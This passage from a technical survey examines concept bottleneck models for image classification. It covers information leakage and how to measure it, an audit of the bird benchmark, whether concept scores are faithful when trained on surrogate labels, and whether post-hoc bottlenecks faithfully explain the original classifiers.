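The proof shows that such a head exists, but training may not find it, and real activations may fit a flat subspace only approximately. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore trained a linear decoder to rebuild real activations from random scores. Its error fell steadily as they added vectors, which supports the explanation.

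Tapli and colleagues try to prevent the problem by putting a ReLU inside the concept projection, so that the projection and the head no longer merge into one linear step. This may not be enough, because the projection learns to match the similarities between concept words and the image vector of a model such as CLIP. Those similarities are weighted sums of the normalised image vector's entries, so with enough random words the head might recover that vector instead.

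### Leakage and how to measure it

Random vectors are an extreme case of leakage, in which the concept scores carry class information that isn't part of the concepts' meaning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example. A model recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread.

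One test is to replace the concepts with random words or vectors, or to shuffle the concept labels among the images before training, and see how accurate the model remains. This shows how weak accuracy is as evidence about the concepts, but it does not measure how much a particular model with real concepts leaks.

To test whether the head relies on leaked information, one can replace the model's concept scores with the true concept values. If it does, accuracy falls because the replacement removes that information. Parisini and colleagues compare the result with the accuracy of a separate head trained on true values, so that accuracy lost because the list has too few concepts isn't counted as leakage. They trained two models on a synthetic dataset of 3D shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the classes with 100% accuracy. When given true concept values, one matched the separate head,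 while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

A large shortfall is a clear sign of leakage, but a small one doesn't rule it out. The test is also harder to apply to post-hoc models. Park (2026) points out in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that Label-free CBM's concepts have continuous scores, never yes-or-no values, so an intervention has to replace one score with another. Whoever intervenes must choose a score to mean "present", and accuracy could fall because of leakage or because that score was a bad choice.

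Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage with mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty itself is the entropy $H$. With $c_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $s_i$ for its score and $y$ for the class, the concepts-task leakage is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(s_i, y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

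If knowing whether a bird has a white tail removes 10% of the uncertainty about its species, but the white-tail score removes 30%, CTL is 0.2. Interconcept leakage applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Write $J(u, v) = I(u, v) / \sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}$ for the mutual information of two quantities, scaled by their entropies. Then

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; J(s_i, s_j) - J(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

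Across eight experiments, the correlation between average CTL and the shortfall from true concept values ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlations for ICL were usually somewhat lower.

CTL measures one score at a time, so it can miss information that is only available from several scores together. Suppose one score is pure noise and another is the same noise plus 1 for zebras. If the noise is large, neither score alone is much use for predicting the class, but a linear head can subtract the first from the second to get 1 for every zebra and 0 for everything else. Random vectors can spread class information over many scores in a similar way. Both measures also need true concept labels, which post-hoc methods are meant to avoid needing.

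Some design choices make leakage more likely. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when a linear head had to learn a non-linear task. Unbounded scores for yes-or-no concepts also leaked more than probabilities did. Their experiments used models trained on concept labels, but post-hoc CBMs often combine an incomplete concept list, a linear head and unbounded scores.

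### Leakage with surrogate labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from surrogate labels. To compute their measure, LEAK, they rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They then train linear classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with the true labels and once with the model's scores. LEAK is the average amount by which the classifiers trained on the scores do better, on a scale from 0 to 1.

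One task was to predict the gender of celebrities in the CelebA photographs from 39 attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | CelebA: class F1 | CelebA: LEAK | Birds: class F1 | Birds: LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, human labels | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
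| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, the two models trained with surrogate labels, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, predicted the class better than the standard bottleneck but predicted the concepts worse. The average concept AUC was 0.75 for the standard bottleneck, 0.41 for Label-free CBM and 0.32 for VLG-CBM. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than random guessing, which is surprising for trained concepts, so the ordering of the models is probably more reliable than the values.

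The low LEAK values for birds are only weak evidence against leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that, with the usual species-wide labels, a head trained on true bird concepts classified every bird correctly. The models' scores can hardly improve on that, so LEAK can stay near zero even if the scores contain information unrelated to their names. CTL has the same weakness because it also subtracts the information in the true labels.

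### An audit of the bird benchmark

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels annotators gave each photograph with the species-wide labels. The two agreed for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. The best classifier trained on the per-photograph labels identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The named concepts could support accuracy above 37.5%, because only one person labelled each photograph and yes-or-no answers leave out visual detail, but they don't seem to explain the higher figures on their own.

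To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They trained the scores on species-wide concept labels, froze them, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict the species from the scores.

| Area available to a score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
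| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

They conclude that most of the class information comes from outside a local patch. But smaller patches also make the concepts harder to recognise, and the networks may differ in other ways, so part of the fall in accuracy probably comes from losing evidence for the concepts rather than from removing leakage. Training the scores to predict the species as well as the concepts gives clearer evidence. With 33-pixel patches, this raised species accuracy to 55.0% and lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

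Even local scores did not always come from the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the score peaked near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With per-photograph labels, it did so for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts. The head is a good clue to the species, and with species-wide labels, anything that helps identify the species also helps predict every concept.

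The length of the activation vector can also carry class information, because a longer vector makes all dot products larger. In a standard bottleneck model, Saralajew and colleagues removed the effect of length by scaling both the activations and the concept vectors to length 1. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

A common remedy for leakage is to give the head only zeros and ones, so that small differences between scores can't carry hidden information. This can reduce accuracy only slightly. In Park's experiments, a bird model with binary concepts reached 67.3%, compared with 67.5% for one with probabilities. However, binary values can still identify the species if the training labels identify it. The audit also covered a Concept Embedding Model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. A linear classifier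 on its scores identified 69.7% of the birds before the scores were rounded and 69.5% after. The model itself reached 76.9% because its head uses the vectors, which contain more class information than the scores.

All the audited models learned from human concept labels, so the figures don't apply directly to post-hoc CBMs. But PCBM's bird experiments used the same 112 concepts, so meaningless concepts might have given accurate predictions there too.

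### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. The paper recommends aiming for "benign leakage", which leaves the concepts usable.

The definition splits the representation of each concept into a part $\bar C_i$, which a user's correction changes, and a residual $R_i$. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the class, $C$ for the true concepts and $\hat C$ for their representations, with the subscript $-i$ for all concepts except $i$. Leakage is benign if

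$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The first condition means that the residuals contain all the information about the class that is in the image but not in the true concepts. The second means that the part a user can correct gives the head as much information about the class as the true concept would. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by adding a training penalty for wrong predictions made when every concept has its true value.

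The main test used only 22 of the bird concepts. A model with 500 extra unnamed units and the penalty reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to avoid leakage. Their concept AUCs were 93.7% and 93.9%, and correcting concepts still improved the leaky model's predictions. The two models also shared an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights for each class. Two non-leaky models with different random starts shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the penalty shared 2.01 with the non-leaky one.

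This disproves the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. It is weaker evidence that the leaky model's explanations are adequate, because many small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Five concepts that contribute 0.4 each add 2.0 to a logit, while 500 unnamed units that contribute 0.01 each add 5.0. Given their accuracies, the two models must also disagree on at least a quarter of the birds, and the named concepts may not explain why. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but considers them useful, which is reasonable as long as users know they are partial.

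Leakage can itself cause predictions to improve after corrections. A Concept Embedding Model has one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. On the bird data, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector matching the true value contained more information about the class than the other. A correction could therefore help for reasons unrelated to the concept.

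The defence fits PCBM-h better than other post-hoc models, because PCBM-h keeps its residual separate from the concept scores. In PCBM and Label-free CBM, any leaked information is in the scores, so correcting a score overwrites it. The proposed penalty also requires true concept values for the training images, which post-hoc models usually lack.

### Do fewer concepts per decision help?

Limiting the number of concepts, as NEC and NCC do, makes it harder to recover the activations from random scores. The reconstruction head generally needs a weight on every score for every class, and five random vectors contain much less information than 800. The limit is less effective when the bank is very large, because a few of its vectors may point in useful directions by chance.

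However, a sparse head doesn't change what each score contains. In the study by Debole and colleagues, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM had sparse heads, but their scores still leaked heavily on CelebA. If a score is effectively a class detector, one weight is enough to predict that class. This probably explains why VLG-CBM, with its class-specific labels, stayed accurate with random words in the tests by De Santis and colleagues.

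### What leakage does to a ranking of concepts

Ranking concepts by weight or by IG does not test whether their names are accurate. Suppose the two arbitrary vectors in the toy model are named "record" and "handle", two words from the Roman-law list. With a zero baseline, IG attributes 2.65 to "record" and 0.55 to "handle". These add up to the zebra logit of 3.2, so completeness holds, and "record" ranks as the main reason for "zebra".

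The ranking may not even be unique. Add a third concept, "links", with the vector (3, 1), which is the sum of the other two. Its score is 10, and two different heads now give the same logit for every image:

| Head | "record" | "handle" | "links" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.53, 0.11, 0 | 2.65 | 0.55 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Weights 0.42, 0, 0.11 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

If the bank has more concepts than the activations have dimensions, a linear projection always allows different sets of concept weights to give the same predictions. The sparsity penalty determines which weights are chosen, and "links" moves from last place to second although no prediction changes.

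Leakage can also distort the rankings of sensible concepts. If a tumour-grade score also encodes signs that the cancer has spread, IG attributes the effect of both to tumour grade. In Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison, the leaky model trained without the penalty shared only about two of its top five weights with the non-leaky model, which suggests that the distortion can be large. IG doesn't prevent this distortion, because with a linear head it multiplies the same weights by the scores.

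## Do the concept scores match the concepts they are named after?

A model can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless, so the concept scores need to be tested separately. In an early comparison from 2020, Koh and colleagues trained a network to grade knee x-rays without concept labels. They then trained linear probes, which are linear models that predict a concept from the network's activations, for each of the ten clinical findings. They tried several layers and kept the best.

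The probes' typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for bottleneck models trained on the findings from the start. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, because Koh and colleagues scaled each finding to a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between predicted and true findings was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottlenecks.

On birds, the probes have an error rate of 9% and the bottlenecks 3%. Both rates look low because most birds lack most of the attributes. The F1 score shows the difference better because it ignores attributes correctly marked absent. It is 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottlenecks. The x-ray results are stronger evidence because radiologists assessed the findings in each x-ray, while the bird labels are the same for a whole species.

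These probes had an advantage that most post-hoc CBMs lack, because they learned from true concept labels on the task's own images.

### A definition of concept faithfulness

Schmalwasser and colleagues define concept faithfulness with a formula. Write $\pi_\theta$ for a projection with weights $\theta$, $c$ for the true concept values of image $x$, and $P_{\text{task}}$ for the distribution of images and concept values in the task. A faithful projection minimises the expected error

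$$J_{\text{task}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c) \sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(f(x)),\, c)\big]$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between scores and true values. The head does not appear in the definition. A projection can therefore be faithful even if the head exploits leaked information.

The definition is also relative, so if the backbone never learned a concept, the best available projection counts as faithful even though it makes many mistakes. The best possible linear probe on the x-ray network would qualify, although its correlation with the findings might be little better than 0.72. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that a faithful projection returns the expected concept value for every image, but this holds only if the chosen kind of projection is flexible enough. In practice, users also want to know how large the remaining error is.

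Directly minimising $J_{\text{task}}$ requires true concept labels for the task's images. Post-hoc methods instead use labelled images from elsewhere or surrogate labels, and each substitute can produce a different projection.

### Concepts learned on other images

PCBM can learn "striped" from the general picture collection Broden and then apply the concept vector to birds. The word may mean the same in both places, but striped fabric and striped feathers look different. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the images change while the rule for labelling them stays the same. A result from the theory of domain adaptation limits the damage:

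$$J_{\text{task}}(\theta) \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

Here both errors are average absolute errors, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the kind of images used to learn the concept. The divergence $\hat d$ measures how different the two sets of images are, based on how much more often two candidate projections can disagree on one set than on the other. The term $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of images, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single projection could have on the two sets.

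Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible because the concept means the same in both sets. This is optimistic, because a shared meaning guarantees only that one labelling rule is correct for both sets, and a linear function of the activations may not be able to express that rule.

To estimate the divergence, they train a linear classifier to tell from an image's activations which set it came from. If this classifier is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of new images, then

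$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

If the sets are indistinguishable, the classifier is wrong half the time and the divergence is 0. An error rate of 40% gives a divergence of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4, which adds 0.2 to the bound. An error rate of 10% gives 1.6, which adds 0.8. In that case, a projection with an error of 0.05 on its own images has a bound of at least 0.85. This guarantee is nearly useless for scores between 0 and 1, because their error cannot exceed 1 anyway. The estimate is more useful for comparing sets of example images than for certifying a single set.

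As a comparison, it did well on Elements, a dataset that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, created for testing concept vectors. A program draws simple objects and controls the colour, shape, texture and position of each. Schmalwasser and colleagues used images of single objects as the task and compared four sources of concept examples:

- the task's own single-object images
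- images of several objects that all have the concept
- images of several objects, at least one of which has it
- abstract patterns

They learned the concepts on each set, tested them on every set, and recorded how much the error changed from the set used for learning to the set used for testing. Over the 16 pairings, the correlation between this change and the estimated divergence was above 0.9. The abstract patterns had the highest divergences and the largest changes in error. Four of the pairings match a set with itself, so both numbers should be close to zero, which may have raised the correlation.

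A similar test on photographs matched concepts from Broden and the bird dataset, such as "beak" and "bill". The correlation was above 0.85, but two image sets allow only four pairings.

A high divergence can also be a false alarm. If one set has white backgrounds and the other has grey ones, a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, even if the background doesn't affect the concept projection.

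### Example images can also mislead without a shift

The term $J_{\text{aux}}$ can be large too, and it depends on which images serve as negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues learned vectors for clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, from a network that detects melanoma. With random lesion images as negatives, the classifiers behind the vectors were 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. With images that experts had marked as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. Classifiers for simpler features, such as a ruler in the picture, were 80% to 90% accurate.

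A vector can also mix concepts because of the images used to train the backbone. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which only triangles were red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" then pointed partly in the same direction, and TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles". The network almost certainly did not need red to recognise the class, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle.

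Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts can point partly away from one another. This often happened with colours, so the vector for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

### Which label errors do harm?

With surrogate labels, the projection learns from the task's own images, which avoids the shift between image sets. Label-free CBM gets these labels from CLIP, and VLG-CBM gets them from the object detector Grounding DINO. Both labeling models make mistakes, and Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the harm from these mistakes depends on their pattern as well as their number.

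Take one concept and a linear projection. Let $\hat c$ be the projection's output, $\tilde c$ the surrogate label and $c^*$ the true label. For the usual losses, the gradient for the weight on activation $a_j$ is proportional to the average of (output − label) × $a_j$. Training on the surrogate labels ends when this is zero for every activation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\, a_j\big] = 0$$

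To check whether the same weights also minimise the error on the true labels, compute that gradient and split it in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - c^*)\, a_j\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\, a_j\big]}_{=\,0} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c^*)\, a_j\big] = \mathbb{E}[\delta\, a_j]$$

Here $\delta = \tilde c - c^*$ is the label error. The loss is convex, so a zero gradient means no other weights give a lower loss. The projection is therefore faithful exactly when the average of $\delta\, a_j$ is zero for every activation $a_j$. This holds when the labels are correct, and it can also hold when some are wrong, if the positive and negative products cancel in each average.

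Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that reports "boat" wherever it detects water. Suppose the backbone has one activation for hulls and one for water, and the task has four equally common kinds of image:

| Image | Hull | Water | True label | Surrogate label | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat at sea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Boat on a trailer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
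| Empty sea | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With true labels, a least-squares fit gives the hull a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0. The surrogate labels are wrong only for the empty sea. The average of label error times activation is 0 for the hull but 1/4 for water, so fitting to the surrogate labels gives both activations a weight of 2/3. An empty sea then gets the same "boat" score as a boat on a trailer. More photographs would not help, because the same mistake would recur in every picture of an empty sea.

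Suppose the errors are independent of the image and average zero. Then $\mathbb{E}[\delta\, a_j] = \mathbb{E}[\delta]\,\mathbb{E}[a_j] = 0$, and with enough images the projection is the same as with true labels.

Yes-or-no labels cannot meet this condition exactly, because a wrong label for a boat is always too low and a wrong label for anything else is always too high. If each label flips with probability $p$, the average error is $p(1 - 2c^*)$, which is $-p$ for boats and $+p$ for everything else. Fortunately, the effect is mild. In a least-squares fit with a constant term, every score $s$ becomes

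$$(1 - 2p)\,s + p$$

With $p = 0.25$, a score of 1 becomes 0.75, a score of 0 becomes 0.25, and a score of 0.5 does not change. The scores move closer together, but the same images still score above 0.5.

### The Elements experiment

Elements allows a direct test of the scores because the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes is known. It has 36 classes, such as "red striped square". Schmalwasser and colleagues compared a head trained in the usual way with one that applies the true rule, which picks "red striped square" when the scores indicate red, striped and square. If the scores match their names, both heads should classify well.

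| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Learned head | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
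| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The first four rows are PCBMs, the next three are Label-free CBMs, and the last is a VLG-CBM. DINOv3 is an image model used here in place of CLIP. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

The learned head is almost perfect in every row because it adapts to whatever the scores contain, as it does with random vectors. If the "red" score were high for blue objects, the head would learn to use a high "red" score as evidence for blue. The true rule is fixed, so it fails when the scores don't match their names.

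The row with random label errors confirms the analysis above. The projection trained on those labels agreed with them only 75% of the time, but agreed with the true labels 98% of the time.

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to how well the true rule works. With Grounding DINO labels, concept accuracy is 85%, yet the rule almost always fails. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of one colour, one shape and one texture, there are at least ten concepts and each image shows only three, so always answering "absent" would be right at least 70% of the time.

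The second row has the opposite problem, with 70% concept accuracy but a rule that works 99% of the time. Several striped objects probably produce a stronger signal than one, which would make the threshold for "present" too high for single objects. The correct colour, shape and texture would still get the highest scores.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the angle between each learned concept vector and one trained on true labels. This test is hard to interpret too, because the cosine similarity was 0.02 both for the projection trained with random label errors, which was 98% accurate, and for the one trained on Grounding DINO labels. A large activation space can contain many directions that separate the same images, so a vector can point in a different direction from the one trained on true labels and still separate the images well.

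### Why did the least correlated errors do the most damage?

Schmalwasser and colleagues measure how systematic the surrogate errors are by correlating each concept's label errors with each activation and averaging the absolute values. Grounding DINO has the lowest, and so best, average at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, and they call Grounding DINO the preferred choice under this criterion. But ranking the labellers by the accuracy of the true rule reverses the order, with DINOv3 at 78%, CLIP at 54% and Grounding DINO at 4%.

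The three averages are very close, so the ranking may not mean much. There are also several reasons why a low average correlation can accompany a bad projection:

- **Correlation ignores the size of the errors.** Schmalwasser and colleagues themselves say that errors do harm when they are both large and correlated with the activations, so the correlation should not be used alone.
- **The average hides concentrated errors.** Suppose a concept's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with 5 activations and 0.05 with 95 others. The average is only 0.09, but the 5 activations may be the ones that represent the concept.
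- **A few bad concepts can ruin the classification.** Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but struggled to detect other concepts. The true rule needs the colour, the shape and the texture, so it fails if any one of them is wrong.
- **Correlation subtracts the averages, while the condition for faithfulness does not.** Errors that scatter randomly around +0.2 are uncorrelated with every activation, yet their average product with a positive activation is not zero.

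VLG-CBM and Label-free CBM also train the projection with different losses, so the models differ in more than their labels. The measure can show that errors are systematic, but the Elements results don't support using it to choose a labeller.

### From simple shapes to photographs

Grounding DINO was trained on photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its poor result to the unfamiliar images, which show geometric shapes on a white background. Debole and colleagues compared surrogate labels with reference labels on both synthetic images and photographs, which provides a way to check this explanation. In the table, the first number is precision, the share of predicted concepts that are present, and the second is recall, the share of present concepts that are predicted. The multimodal model is a small version of LLaVA.

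| Labeller | Synthetic 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO was far better on birds than on synthetic shapes, so the 4% from Elements probably makes it look worse than it is on photographs. The ranking of the methods also changes on birds, where the concept AUC was 0.79 for VLG-CBM, which uses Grounding DINO, and 0.25 for Label-free CBM. Grounding DINO can still label photographs poorly, since its precision and recall for faces were only a little above one half.

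The bird figures may also make LLaVA and Grounding DINO look more accurate than they are. Debole and colleagues included the species in LLaVA's prompt, so its answers could reflect general facts about the bird rather than the image. If they ran Grounding DINO only on the concepts listed for each species, as the original VLG-CBM does, it had few chances to detect a concept that was absent.

Systematic errors do occur on photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues examined 50 of the bird concepts and found significant correlations between label errors and activations for all three of their labellers. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also reports that CLIP's scores match expert-defined concepts poorly, especially when the distinctions are fine. The Elements experiment therefore demonstrates a real mechanism, but the harm from that mechanism has to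 be measured on each dataset.

### Checks with few or no concept labels

The divergence estimate is practical for PCBM because it needs no concept labels for the task's images. In the bird test, however, the negative examples were task images known to lack the concept. Without labels, a user would have to use random task images, some of which would contain the concept.

The estimate also cannot detect bad surrogate labels, because a projection trained on the task's own images has a divergence of about zero however wrong its labels are. Measuring the size of the label errors, or their correlation with the activations, requires true concept labels for at least a sample of images. The true-rule head needs only class labels for the test images, but few real tasks have a known rule from concepts to classes.

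For most users, the best check is to label a small sample of task images by hand and compare the labels with the concept scores. Debole and colleagues recommend using AUC rather than accuracy for this comparison, because accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. The sample also needs enough positive examples. If a concept appears in 2% of images, a random sample of 200 will include only about four that show it.

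The same labels can also improve the scores. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a few labelled examples per class to correct CLIP's scores. *Concepts Worth Having* proposes VH-CBM, which predicts a concept for a new image mainly from expert-labelled images with similar embeddings, the vectors that a model such as CLIP computes. The similarity of two embeddings $z$ and $z'$ falls with the distance between them:

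$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The model is a Gaussian process that learns the values of $\alpha$ and $\rho$. It also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps to decide which concepts an expert should label next. VH-CBM's concepts were more accurate than those of methods that used only surrogate labels, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the images.

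A concept score that matches human labels well may still depend on the wrong evidence. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the regions relevant to certain concepts in a photograph of a hummingbird. The scores of several of those concepts rose instead of falling, and the model still identified the species correctly. Detecting this problem requires changing the image as well as checking the labels.

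## Does the bottleneck explain the original classifier or only itself?

Even if every concept score measured the concept it was named after, a post-hoc CBM might reach its predictions differently from the original classifier. It keeps the original's backbone but replaces the last layer with a new head, which is trained on the true class labels, not the original's predictions. The new head's weights explain the post-hoc CBM's own predictions, but they explain the original's only if the two classifiers work alike.

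### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Suppose the earlier classifier, which recognises gulls from the presence of the sea, and the bottleneck model, which looks for a yellow beak, are both used to tell gulls from crows.

| Photograph | Original (uses the sea) | Bottleneck (uses the beak) |
|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea | gull | gull |
| Crow in a field | crow | crow |
| Gull in a car park | crow (wrong) | gull |
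| Crow by the sea | gull (wrong) | crow |
| Gull over the sea, beak hidden | gull | crow (wrong) |
| Crow in a field, yellow berry in its beak | crow | gull (wrong) |

Each model is right about four of the six photographs, but they agree on only two.

The accuracies of two models only loosely limit how often the models disagree. Two models with accuracies $p$ and $q$ disagree on at least $|p - q|$ of the images and can disagree on up to $(1-p) + (1-q)$ of them. On the bird photographs, the original network's accuracy was 0.612 and PCBM's was 0.588, so the two could disagree on between 2.4% and 80% of the images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare predictions image by image, but only between PCBM and PCBM-h.

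### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of images that get the same label from both models, whether or not the original is right:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y^{\text{original}}_n = \hat y^{\text{bottleneck}}_n\}$$

In the table it is 2/6, or 33%. Comparing the models' output probabilities is stricter, because this measure counts them as agreeing even when the original gives "gull" a probability of 99% and the bottleneck gives it 51%.

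Some methods are designed for fidelity. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) trains one model to predict concepts and a second to reproduce a black box's predictions from those concepts. *SurroCBM* (2023) lists fidelity as a requirement for reliable explanations. *DiConStruct* (2024) reports both fidelity and concept accuracy for bird photographs and a fraud dataset. Its "local" versions had higher fidelity than a bottleneck model trained to imitate the black box, but they received the black box's score as an input, so they could match its predictions without capturing the reasons for them.

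Other methods use the original as a guide and then report accuracy. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start with a black-box "teacher" and a large pool of sparse autoencoder units. In each round, they fit the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far. Let $R$ be what this fit leaves unexplained, and $q_j$ the list of concept $j$'s scores over all examples. The next concept is

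$$j^* = \arg\max_j \frac{\lVert q_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert q_j \rVert}$$

The search covers only concepts found in parts of the image that matter to the teacher's prediction but not yet to the bottleneck's. Across six image datasets, this gave an average of 145 concepts and an accuracy 0.4 points below the teacher's. Choosing concepts at random gave 231 concepts and a gap of 2.1 points.

The final head, however, trains on the true labels, so its predictions can diverge from the teacher's. In one test on medical text, the bottleneck's accuracy, averaged over classes, was 43.8%, about 16 points above its weak teacher's. The two must therefore disagree on at least about 16% of the sentences, averaged the same way. This disagreement makes the bottleneck a worse explanation of the teacher, even though it classifies better.

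### What reconstruction guarantees

Kůr and colleagues analyse explanations that keep the original's last layers. An encoder turns the activations $a$ into concept scores $s$, and a decoder turns the scores back into rebuilt activations $\hat a$. The original layers, written $F$, then compute $F(\hat a)$ in place of $F(a)$. An attribution method divides this rebuilt output among the concepts, so an explanation can go wrong in two places:

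$$\text{attribution error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} + \text{additivity error}$$

The attribution, fidelity and additivity errors are root-mean-square differences over the images. The attribution error is the difference between $F(a)$ and the total of the attributions plus the output when all concepts are zero. The fidelity error is the difference between $F(a)$ and $F(\hat a)$, and the additivity error is the difference between $F(\hat a)$ and the same total.

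If the original classifier's zebra logit is $0.75 a_1 + 0.95 a_2$, the zebra image with activations (3, 1) has a logit of 3.2. If "stripes", with the vector (1, 1), is the only concept, the closest reconstruction is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2), whose logit is 3.4. Stripes therefore get an attribution of 3.4. The additivity error is 0 because the attribution equals the reconstruction's logit, but the fidelity error is 0.2 because that logit differs from the original's.

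The framework covers three attribution rules: occlusion, gradient times input, and insertion, which adds one concept to an empty set. If the output is affine in the scores (a weighted sum plus a constant), each concept adds the same amount whatever the other scores are. All three rules then give weight times score, as IG does with a linear head, and the additivity error is zero.

For the earlier product of two scores at (2, 1), the output is 2, but the attributions add up to 0 under insertion and 4 under the other two rules. IG isn't one of these three rules, but its additivity error is zero even here because of completeness, provided the program uses enough steps. Its attributions still have the full fidelity error.

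The quality of the reconstruction limits that error:

$$\text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

Here $L$ is the most the output can change per unit of change in the activations. For a single logit computed by a linear last layer, it is the length of the weight vector. In the example, $L$ is 1.21 and the reconstruction is off by 1.41, so the bound is 1.71, far above the actual error of 0.2. The bound is loose because the error lies in the direction (1, −1), along which the logit barely changes.

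Real networks behave similarly. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Kůr and colleagues tested five kinds of encoder and decoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier, where errors at different positions in the image partly cancel. With a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error.

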